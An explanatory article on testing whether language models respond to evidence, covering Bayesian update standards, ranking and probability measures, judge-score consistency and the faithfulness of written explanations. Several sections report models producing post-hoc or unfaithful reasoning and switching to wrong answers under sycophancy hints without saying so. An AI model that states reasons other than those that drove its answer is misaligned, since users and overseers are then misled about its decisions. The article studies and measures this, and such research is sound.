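# Measuring whether AI models respond to evidence: explanations, rankings, and why they diverge

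## What does it mean for a model's output to respond to evidence?

People use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to suggest diagnoses, grade essays and answer questions. The model often returns a decision and written reasons for it. Evidence-sensitivity is how far, and in which direction, an output changes when the evidence in the input changes. Researchers measure it by altering one piece of information, running the model again and comparing the outputs. They can compare the decisions or the reasons, and the two comparisons may give different results.

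A patient comes to hospital with shortness of breath, a mild fever and pleuritic pain, a sharp chest pain on breathing in. A model reads the notes and ranks the possible diagnoses: pulmonary infarction (the death of lung tissue after a clot cuts off its blood supply), then pneumonia, then heart failure. Below the list, it writes a paragraph citing the pain and breathlessness as its reasons for ranking infarction first. A tester then deletes the sentence about the pain and runs the model on the shortened notes. The list and the paragraph may each change or stay the same.

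The model's answer here is the ranked list, but in other tasks it is a single label, a score or a set of probabilities. The explanation is the text, written before or after the answer, in which the model gives its reasons. Deleting the pain is an evidence edit, a controlled change that adds, removes or reverses one piece of information. A control edit is a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant sentence. For instance, *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds repeated findings and clinically irrelevant text, which contain no new diagnostic information.

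The contrast between the two kinds of edit has a precedent in software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presents the CheckList method for testing language software, separates invariance tests from directional expectation tests. The tester changes the input in both, expecting the same prediction in an invariance test and a particular change in the prediction in a directional expectation test. Neither test requires a known correct answer, because the tester compares the model's predictions with each other. Even without an edit, a model's output can vary between runs. The size of that variation is the noise floor, and a change has to exceed it before anyone can attribute the change to the edit.

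Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the system's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation loses information because it only approximates the process behind a decision, so nearly every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

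### The four outcomes of an edit

An edit can change both outputs, neither of them, only the answer or only the explanation. For the patient with chest pain, the deletion might turn out in any of these ways:

| | Explanation changes | Explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes** | Pneumonia moves to first place, and the model now cites the fever | Pneumonia moves to first place, and the model gives the same reasons as before |
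| **Answer stays the same** | Infarction stays first, and the model now cites only the breathlessness | Infarction stays first, for the same reasons as before |

None of the four is an error in itself, because whether the outputs should change depends on the edit. If the tester removed the pain and it was the main evidence for infarction, both outputs should change. If the tester only reworded the sentence about the pain, a change in both would be a fault. A response can also go in the wrong direction, as when a model becomes more confident of infarction after the tester removes the pain.

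Suppose instead that the notes include a scan showing the clot. The pain then adds very little, so infarction should stay first without it. The explanation needs to change only if the model originally cited the pain as a reason. In that case the model should drop that reason, and a change in the explanation alone is correct. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) makes a similar point about combinations of findings. Several signs of asthma may overlap, so that each adds less than it would alone, and evidence for pneumonia may properly lower a model's preference for asthma. The paper does not count such effects as errors by default.

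A model's answer can legitimately change while its explanation stays the same, though this case looks the most suspicious because the explanation doesn't reflect whatever changed the answer. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) uses a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first sentence might be "A woman is in the park." The explanation "A woman is a person" correctly supports the label "entailment" if the second sentence is "A person is in the park", and it supports "contradiction" equally well if the second sentence is "No person is in the park".

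An explanation may also state a rule that covers both versions of the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps a reader better predict the model's answers to similar inputs. In its example, the model gives different answers for two heart patients whose profiles differ only in age, so a faithful explanation should mention the influence of age. By this principle, the same explanation could accompany either version of the hospital notes if it said that the model would favor infarction when pleuritic pain is present and pneumonia when it is absent.

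### How far the answer should move

Judging any of these outcomes requires some idea of how much the model's output should change in response to the edit. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which calculates the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence from its probability beforehand (the prior) and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis.

*Bayes Theorem for the Clinician* (Hall and Round, 1990) cites a study in which 80% of patients with a pulmonary infarct had pleuritic pain, against 5% of other patients, so the pain is 16 times as common with an infarct as without one. Suppose that 20% of patients have an infarct, which is odds of 1 to 4. For a patient with the pain, multiplying by 16 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. On these figures, and leaving other symptoms aside, deleting the pain from the case description should lower a model's probability of infarction from 80%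 to 20%. Infarction could still rank first, depending on how the other diagnoses divide the remaining 80%. If there were five of them at 16% each, infarction would stay first despite falling 60 percentage points.

With several diseases the rule takes this form, where D is a disease and F a finding:

P(D given F) = P(F given D) × P(D) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the diseases

Suppose diseases A, B and C start at 60%, 30% and 10%, and a finding has probability 0.3 under A, 0.5 under B and 0.4 under C. Multiplying each disease's starting probability by the probability of the finding under that disease gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.04, which sum to 0.37. Dividing each product by that sum gives the probabilities after one finding. A second, independent finding of the same strength requires the same calculation, starting from these updated probabilities.

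| Disease | Start | Probability of each finding under the disease | After one finding | After two findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.3 | 48.6% | 37.2% |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 40.5% | 51.7% |
| C | 10% | 0.4 | 10.8% | 11.0% |

The two findings favor B over A equally, but only the second should put B ahead. The odds of A over B start at 2 to 1, and each finding multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, reducing them to 1.2 to 1 and then 0.72 to 1. Hall and Round also describe a logarithmic version, in which successive pieces of evidence add up. On a base-2 scale, A's lead starts at 1, and the correct response to each finding is to subtract about 0.74, leaving 0.26 and then −0.47.

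The probability of disease C hardly changes, because the finding is more probable under C than under A but less probable than under B. C therefore becomes more likely relative to A and less likely relative to B. Liao and colleagues call medical evidence "diagnosis-relative" because the same finding can support one disease, support its competitor or count against a third.

They also warn that deleting a finding differs from denying it. Removing "no chest pain" from the notes withholds that information but does not assert that the patient has chest pain. In the three-disease case, A should be at 60% if the notes do not mention the finding. If the notes state that the finding is absent, the probabilities of that absence under A, B and C are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, so the model should give about 66.7% for A, 23.8% for B and 9.5% for C. A tester who deletes the finding and expects the second set of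 figures will mark a correct model wrong.

The figures in the last column of the table also rest on the assumption that the two findings are conditionally independent. Multiplying in the second finding is legitimate only if, once the disease is known, one finding gives no further information about the other. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, give the example of a dog that barks more when its owner is out. The owner is more often at home after 6 pm, so the time of day gives some indication of whether the dog will bark, but not to someone who already knows whether the owner is home. Hall and Round describe the opposite extreme, in which two tests come out positive in exactly the same patients. The second test then adds nothing, and the probabilities should stay at 48.6%, 40.5% and 10.8%. So the proper response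 to a second finding could be a fall of 11 points for A or no change, depending on what the notes already contain.

Bayes' rule also applies to control edits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that evidence which fits two possibilities equally well should not change the ratio of our confidence in them, so someone who was twice as confident in one should remain so. Likewise, a sentence that is equally probable under A, B and C should leave them at 60%, 30% and 10%.

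The rule does not settle the starting probabilities, and philosophers disagree about how far those chosen without evidence are open to criticism. A model that began with A and B nearly level could change its first choice after one finding, while a model that began with A at 60% and B at 30% should not, and both would have updated correctly. A tester can take the other probabilities the rule needs from clinical data, as Hall and Round do. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) take them from the model. They compute how probable the model makes the evidence under each of two hypotheses, and the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities is the expected update. They compare it with the observed update, the actual change in the model's log odds between the two hypotheses. This checks whether a model is consistent with its own probabilities,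 so a model with mistaken medical beliefs could still do well. It also treats the probabilities that a model assigns to words as its degrees of belief, and Imran and colleagues are unsure how good a proxy that is.

### Explanations before and after the answer

Bayes' rule sets a standard for answers only. For explanations, it matters whether the model gives its answer before its reasons (predict-then-explain) or after them (explain-then-predict). Camburu and colleagues built both arrangements for their sentence-pair task. In their predict-then-explain system, a classifier chose the label, and another component wrote an explanation that began with that label. In their explain-then-predict system, one network wrote an explanation of the sentence pair, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone, without seeing the original sentences.

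Current language models usually lack that restriction. A model that writes out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps before the answer, can still base its answer on the original question, the steps or both. It can therefore decide on an answer before it writes the steps, as Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that a model constructs to justify a predetermined answer. Many recent models also produce a long stretch of thinking before the reasoning they present with the answer, so *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats the instruction, the thinking, the written reasoning and the answer as four separate variables. Any of the first three might or might not influence the answer.

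We can ask whether an explanation describes the model's decision accurately, and whether the model's answer causally depends on it. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls the first property, descriptive faithfulness, "explanatory" faithfulness, and uses "causal" faithfulness for explanations that have both properties. Causal faithfulness is possible only if the explanation comes before the answer, while descriptive faithfulness is possible in either order.

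Description and causal dependence require different experiments. A researcher tests description by editing the patient's notes and checking whether the explanation reflects what changed the answer. Testing causal dependence involves editing the reasoning while keeping the notes the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) does this by inserting a mistake into one step, letting the model continue, and recording whether the final answer changes. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) applies the same idea within the reasoning, where a later step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier step changes the later step's meaning.

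An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A paragraph that the model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer, but it may still report the right reasons. It may also report the wrong ones. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that different parts of the input may influence the model when it explains than when it decides. Conversely, an explanation can affect the answer but leave out a reason behind it. Suppose that the model writes its paragraph about the hospital patient first, cites only the breathlessness, and then ranks infarction at the top. A researcher swaps in a different paragraph and the ranking changes, so the answer does depend on the text. The researcher then restores the original setup and deletes the chest pain from the notes, and the model writes a new paragraph in favor of pneumonia.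 The chest pain had therefore shaped the first paragraph, and through it the ranking, even though the paragraph didn't mention it.

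## What does a change in a ranking show, and what does it hide?

A tester can compare a model's ranked list before and after an evidence edit without access to the model's inner workings. The simplest measure is whether a different candidate takes first place, which is called a top-answer flip. Other measures use more of the list, and some use the probabilities behind it. These measures can give different results for the same edit. They do in the three-disease case, where A starts at 60%, B at 30% and C at 10%, and two equally strong findings then favor B over A.

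### Measures of order

A tester needs only the name of the first candidate to detect a top-answer flip. Presence in the top k means that a particular candidate is among the first k, and the choice of k makes a large difference. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, used lists of ten diagnoses that GPT-4 had produced for 392 published cases. The correct diagnosis was somewhere in the list in 86.7% of cases and at the top in 54.6%. In about a third of cases, then, it was listed below first place and could rise to first without any change in its top-ten status.

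A tester can also compare whole top-k groups. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) measures how much the top-k sets of two rankings overlap. Overlap doesn't depend on order within the group, so it stays the same if A and B trade places in the top two. Change of position, a candidate's new rank minus its old one, reflects the swap, but it is the same for a fall from first to second as for a fall from ninth to tenth.

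Kendall's tau is the share of candidate pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) used it to compare models' rankings of documents with and without added dates. Larger models generally had higher values, meaning that the dates changed their rankings less. A high tau was desirable because the study tested for a bias toward recent dates. If the edit had instead removed important evidence, the same value could have indicated that the model was not using that evidence.

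Tau gives every pair equal weight. In a list of three, swapping the first two candidates gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, and so does swapping the last two. Rank-biased overlap puts more weight on the top. At each depth d, it takes the share of candidates that the two top-d groups have in common, written A_d below, and adds up these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A_1 + p × A_2 + p² × A_3 + …)

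*LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) reports this measure alongside tau, with p set to 0.9, to emphasize stability among the top-ranked systems. That setting is a poor fit for a list of three diseases. Swapping the first two lowers the overlap only from 1 to 0.9, because the first rank by itself has a tenth of the total weight, while swapping the last two gives 0.955. With p at 0.5, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.875. (Both calculations treat the overlap as complete from the third rank on, since the two lists contain the same diseases.)

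### Measures of probability

The remaining measures use the diagnoses' probabilities as well as their order. Liao and colleagues define a diagnosis's margin as the log probability of its option letter minus that of its strongest rival. Log-odds compare two named candidates, so A's margin equals its log-odds over B only while B is the strongest rival. Suppose B started 20 percentage points above C, and an edit swapped their probabilities but left A at 60%. A's margin would stay the same, but its log-odds over B would rise sharply. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, would be 0.2.

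The table applies each measure to the three-disease case, using natural logarithms. Each finding is compared with the state just before it.

| Measure | Formula | Access needed | First finding | Second finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-answer flip | Whether the first candidate differs | Top answer | No | Yes, from A to B |
| Presence in the top 2 | Whether a candidate's rank is 2 or better | First two answers | No change | No change |
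| Change of position | New rank − old rank | Ranked list | 0 for all | A +1, B −1, C 0 |
| Kendall's tau | (Concordant − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs | Ranked list | 1 | 0.33 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | (1 − p) × sum of p^(d−1) × A_d | Ranked list | 1 | 0.9 |
| Change in A's margin | ln P(A) − ln P(strongest rival), after minus before | Probabilities of A and its rivals | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Change in log-odds of A over B | ln (P(A) ÷ P(B)), after minus before | Probabilities of A and B | −0.51 | −0.51 |
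| Total variation distance | Half the sum of absolute changes | Probabilities of all candidates | 0.11 | 0.11 |

None of the order measures detects the effect of the first finding. A tester who relied on them would conclude that the model ignored the first finding and responded to the second, even though it gave both the same weight. A ranking changes only when one candidate's probability passes another's, so whether a finding changes the ranking depends partly on how close the candidates already were. In one case that Liao and colleagues tested, removing a family history of the disease reduced a model's margin by 9.50 without changing its top diagnosis.

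Siegel and colleagues make the same objection to tests of explanations that count only changes in the predicted label. Such a test counts a shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% but misses one from 1% to 49%. If there are only two possible labels, the total variation distances are 0.02 and 0.48, so the missed shift is 24 times as large.

They prefer total variation distance to relative entropy (also called KL divergence), another common way to compare distributions, because it gives the same result whichever distribution comes first and gives less weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which are unlikely to affect the predicted label. The second property can be a drawback in diagnosis. If pleuritic pain should raise the probability of an infarct from 20% to 80% in one patient, it should raise a probability of 0.1% in another to only about 1.6%. The log-odds of infarct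 increase by 2.77 in both patients. The change in log-odds measures how strongly the model weighed the finding, while total variation distance measures how much the finding changed the model's overall answer. However, log-odds are less reliable near zero, where a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as a large change but may be only noise.

### Reducing a distribution to a single score

Automated grading has a similar problem. A model that grades an essay from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each score but usually reports only one score. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that taking the most likely score can erase a difference between two assessments. The proof uses two distributions that each split their probability between the same two scores. If one puts 90% on 3 and 10% on 4, and the other puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 4, the most likely score is 3 for both, but the probability-weighted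 averages are 3.1 and 3.4. In an example from the paper, a model grading a travel blog post put about 62% on 3 and 38% on 4, so the most likely score was 3 and the weighted average was 3.38.

Editing the evidence could therefore shift much of a model's probability from one grade to another without changing the reported grade. The weighted average would reflect that shift, but it also loses information, because a model certain of a 3 has the same average as one split evenly between 2 and 4.

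Wang and colleagues also checked whether scores agreed with pairwise choices, in which the model compares two responses and picks the better one. They counted a conflict when the higher-scoring response lost or tied, and when the scores tied but the model preferred one response. Their alternative method uses a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and takes the weighted average of the scores.

| Model | Conflicts with five-point scores | Conflicts with weighted averages |
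|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |

Ties probably explain part of the improvement, since five-point scores often tie and weighted averages seldom do. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared models' separate scores for two responses with GPT-4's preference between them. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and an equal or higher score in 92.6%, so the two responses tied in over 40% of pairs. But even the weighted averages in *TrustJudge* conflicted with at least one in seven pairwise choices, so rounding cannot explain all the conflicts.

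Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found more disagreement when they tested 13 models as judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They used 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of varying ability, and in the hard set, all six came from a single model. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. On the easy set, agreement ranged from 46.2% for Claude 3 Haiku to 77.7% for GPT-5-Chat. On the hard set, it ranged from 20.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 41.5% for GPT-5-Chat. Chance agreement would be 50% if every comparison had a winner, so many of the hard-set mismatches presumably involve ties.

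The researchers suggest that a model scoring one answer alone relies on a poorly calibrated internal scale, while a second answer gives it something to compare against. But pairwise choices aren't a reliable standard either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model in their main test, still gave incompatible verdicts on 25% of the hard pairs when they reversed the order of the answers. Pairwise choices also may not form a ranking, because a model can choose the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. In *TrustJudge*, Llama-3.1-70B produced such a cycle, or an inconsistent set of ties, in 15.2% of groups of five responses.

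A finer scale is not always better. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. After conversion to a common range, the scores agreed well on tasks with fairly objective criteria, such as judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, but much less on open-ended tasks such as rating summaries. Agreement with human graders was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, whereas Wang and colleagues found fewer conflicts on a 100-point scale. The two studies measure different things, and a model's scores can match its own pairwise choices more closely without matching human judgment more closely. A test of evidence-sensitivity therefore has to keep the scale fixed while the evidence changes.

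### Where the probabilities come from

Margins, log-odds and total variation distance are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. The most direct source is the model's token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt labels the diagnoses with letters and asks for one letter, a tester can read the probability the model assigns to each diagnosis. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that these probabilities are well calibrated for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. It also notes that most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities.

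Probabilities taken from a model's answer options can fail badly on real patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, converted the records of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, whether each patient had sepsis, arrhythmia or heart failure. The probabilities taken from the "yes" and "no" options always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and they distinguished patients with a condition from those without it no better than chance. A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better, so the records contained useful information. Both models are now old, but the result still matters for tests of evidence, because a probability that barely differs between patients is unlikely to respond much to a single finding.

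Token probabilities also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and measured its probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The order of the answers also changed, and the chance that a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%. A tester who changes the instructions along with the evidence could therefore mistake the effect of the instructions for the effect of the evidence. Liao and colleagues add that a model may favor certain option letters or positions, so they accept a strong claim that a model failed only if the result holds when the candidates are reordered.

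If token probabilities are unavailable, the tester can ask the model to state its confidence, but the answers are often too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and even further above accuracy. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A model that already states 99% can barely raise that number when given more supporting evidence.

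Larger and newer models also vary in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared models on medical questions and found the closest match in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Wording also affects confidence. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On average, correct answers received 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones. On one set of trivia questions, replacing a correct answer with another accepted form of it changed the confidence by about twice as much, 0.114.

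Repeated sampling also works without access to token probabilities. The tester runs the same input many times and counts how often each diagnosis comes first. Suppose a model returned one diagnosis per run with the probabilities in the three-disease case. The first finding should reduce A's share from 60% to 48.6%, but with 100 runs before the edit and 100 after it, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so an 11-point fall could still be chance. Halving the error would take 400 runs of each version. The counts also depend on temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Near zero, the model returns its top answer almost every time, so sampling shows little more than whether the top answer changed.

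Relying on a single run is even riskier. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten ratings of each response from 12 models at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the model, an individual rating matched the most frequent one only about 40% to 80% of the time. Agreement between runs doesn't show that an answer is right either, since a model can repeat the same mistake. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement between samples as a measure of confidence and found that models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident on difficult clinical problems.

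Hirosawa and colleagues tried a fourth source, the perplexity of a diagnosis given the case. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For a diagnosis of N tokens, it is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, given the case and the preceding tokens)

If a diagnosis has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means the diagnosis is more predictable from the case. The scoring model must expose its token probabilities, but it need not be the model that produced the diagnosis. The researchers used a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score lists from GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2.

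Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3, against 133.3 for incorrect ones. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis would have a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two-thirds of the time. This advantage was too small to rank the candidates within a list reliably. The correct diagnosis had the lowest perplexity in only about a quarter of the lists that contained it. That is better than the one in ten expected by chance, but much worse than the order in which the models had originally listed the diagnoses. In the 340 GPT-4 lists that contained the correct diagnosis, the model's original order put it first in 214, and ranking by perplexity put it first in 82.

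Perplexity also depends on the length and familiarity of a phrase. In one case, "Metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 9.0 and "Soft tissue metastasis from pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 12.2, though physicians had accepted the first as a correct version of the second. A test of evidence-sensitivity can avoid some of this by scoring the same phrase, such as "pulmonary infarction", against the notes with and without the chest pain, which keeps length and general familiarity constant. Hirosawa and colleagues did not edit the cases, and they left for future work a related control that would score each diagnosis against the wrong patient's notes. Their results therefore don't show how much of a low perplexity comes from the patient's findings and how much from the name of the disease.

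## What does a change in an explanation show, and how can it mislead?

A tester can compare two answers by subtracting their probabilities. Explanations are only text, so the tester has to choose which features to compare. The usual ones are whether the explanation mentions the edited evidence, whether it treats that evidence as supporting or opposing the answer, how much weight it gives the evidence, and how much the text as a whole has changed.

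Suppose that a model gives this explanation for the patient with chest pain: "Sharp pain on breathing in is the main sign of an infarct here. The patient is also breathless, which supports the diagnosis, and a mild fever is compatible with it." The tester then rewrites the notes to state that the patient has no such pain, or makes a control edit that only rewords the original notes. The model might respond in any of these ways:

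| Edit to the notes | New explanation | Mentions the pain? | Direction | Weight | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain denied | "The lack of sharp pain on breathing in is a minor point against an infarct here. But the patient is breathless, which supports the diagnosis, and a mild fever is compatible with it." | Yes | Against an infarct | Minor | Small |
| Pain denied | "The patient is breathless and has a mild fever but no sharp pain on breathing in. An infarct would explain the breathlessness." | Yes | None given | None given | Moderate |
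| Notes reworded | "An infarct is likeliest, chiefly because it hurts to inhale. Shortness of breath points the same way, and a slightly raised temperature is no obstacle." | Yes | For an infarct | Main reason | Large |

The measures disagree in every row. After the control edit, the explanation gives the same reasons in almost entirely different words. A search for the word "pain" would also miss "it hurts to inhale". The explanation that counts the absence of pain against an infarct has reversed its main reason but keeps most of its original wording. The explanation that only lists the symptoms mentions the pain without drawing any conclusion from it.

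### Extracting these features from text

Even measurements of mention, the simplest of these features, depend on the detector. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three detectors to check whether the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning acknowledged a hint in the prompt. In every case, a model had switched to the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. One kind of hint relied on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with people.

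| Detector | All hints | Sycophancy hints |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 38 phrase patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| The same search, then a panel of three models for texts with no match | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The choice of detector also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 when Young used the search and panel, but seventh when Claude was the judge. The detectors measured different things, since a text can contain a hint without presenting it as a reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint to reject it, so word matching can overstate faithfulness. That study used a language model as the judge instead, but its judgments matched human labels only 80% of the time.

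To measure direction, a tester has to identify which diagnosis each finding supports. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to convert 750 diagnostic explanations into networks of findings and diagnoses, with separate links for evidence for and against a diagnosis. Patel, a physician, checked 30 networks against the original texts and found that 98.4% of the links were correct and that the networks captured 94.8% of the relationships explicitly stated in the texts.

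Repeated extractions matched less well. When GPT-5.4 processed the same text twice, the two networks had an average similarity of 0.825 (1 means identical). The average fell to 0.593 when networks Claude Opus 4.7 extracted were compared with GPT-5.4's from the same texts, perhaps partly because the two models worded the same findings differently. A tester who compares networks before and after an edit therefore has to allow for variation in the extraction as well as in the explanations.

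Researchers usually measure the shift in a whole text with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They compare two embeddings, a and b, by cosine similarity:

Cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare GPT-4.1's explanations for versions of each medical case that differed only in the patient's pronouns. The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on which versions were compared. Each comparison was between different versions, so these averages don't indicate how much two explanations of the same version would differ.

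The researchers then read 200 pairs from each comparison, all with similarity scores within 0.01 of the cutoff for the lowest 5%. In some pairs, the model had changed which finding it treated as decisive, which is a change in weight. In others, it had only become more or less assertive. Pairs with almost the same similarity score could therefore differ in the model's reasons or only in its tone.

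Embeddings are also poor at detecting reversals. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual measure of semantic similarity mainly reflects topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about grant funding, identical except that one has "may" and the other "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. If a model changed "pain supports an infarct" to "pain does not support an infarct" in a long explanation, the two versions could easily get a similar score.

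Conversely, differences in style can make explanations look different when their reasons may be the same. *Patterns vs. Patients*, a 2025 comparison of models with mental health professionals, found that the models' written justifications for diagnoses had noticeably different embeddings from the professionals'. It attributes much of the gap to the professionals' short, direct explanations and the models' long, confident ones. One Llama model's justifications also contained nonexistent words, which may have made their embeddings unusual, but the model still tied for third among the models in diagnosis.

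### The Counterfactual Test

None of these features reveals whether the edited evidence affected the answer. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a test that checks this first. Their Counterfactual Test has four steps:

1. Run the model on an input and record its answer.
2. Insert a word or short phrase into the input and run the model again.
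3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed.
4. Check whether the new explanation mentions any of the inserted words. If it doesn't, count it as unfaithful.

In one example, the model read that a man was wearing a black suit and had to judge the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral", because the man might not be tall. When the researchers changed the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction". That answer was reasonable, since the suit was black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The model failed because its explanation did not mention "blue", the word that had changed its answer.

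The researchers tested small models built on T5, an older language model. They chose the insertions either by picking random adjectives and adverbs or by training another model to write insertions that would change the answer. With both methods combined, the highest failure rate was 59% of all inputs, on a set of common-sense questions. At least one insertion changed the answer for 67% of those questions, and in 88% of these cases at least one explanation left out the inserted words.

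The measured failure rate depends on how hard the tester searches. For one model on the sentence-pair task, random insertions exposed unfaithful explanations for 20% of inputs, the trained editor for 27%, and the two together for 37%. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the test, but with 20 insertions per input. The earlier rates came from up to 16 insertions per method, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

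The test also assumes that the explanation should mention the inserted word. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion might instead draw the model's attention to another part of the input, which then determines the answer. They expected such cases to be rare but did not test this. They also checked 800 cases by hand and found no explanations that paraphrased the insertion, though larger models may well paraphrase more.

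Siegel and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model could always pass the Counterfactual Test by repeating its entire input as its explanation, because the explanation would always contain the inserted word. A useful explanation has to mention what influenced the answer and leave out what didn't, but the test checks only the first.

Something close to this happened in their own experiments with Llama 2 models. On one set of common-sense questions, the models' explanations were long and often repeated much of the question. These explanations failed the Counterfactual Test only 24% to 32% of the time, the lowest rates on any of the three tasks. But they mentioned inserted words that barely affected the answer almost as often as influential ones. A diagnostic explanation that begins by restating all the patient's findings would do well on the test for the same reason. Correlational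 tests address this by checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones.

An explanation may mention an inserted word without giving a sensible reason. When Siegel and colleagues added "joyous" to a sentence about horses, a model's probabilities shifted sharply. Its explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny," but joyous horses can be scrawny.

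### Does the explanation support the answer?

An explanation might mention the right evidence and still fit the opposite answer equally well. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example in which GPT-4 cited a hotel review's positive language to explain why the review was genuine, and cited it again to explain why the same review was fake. They argue that a faithful explanation cannot support both an answer and its opposite, and developed a measure of how strongly an explanation favors one over the other.

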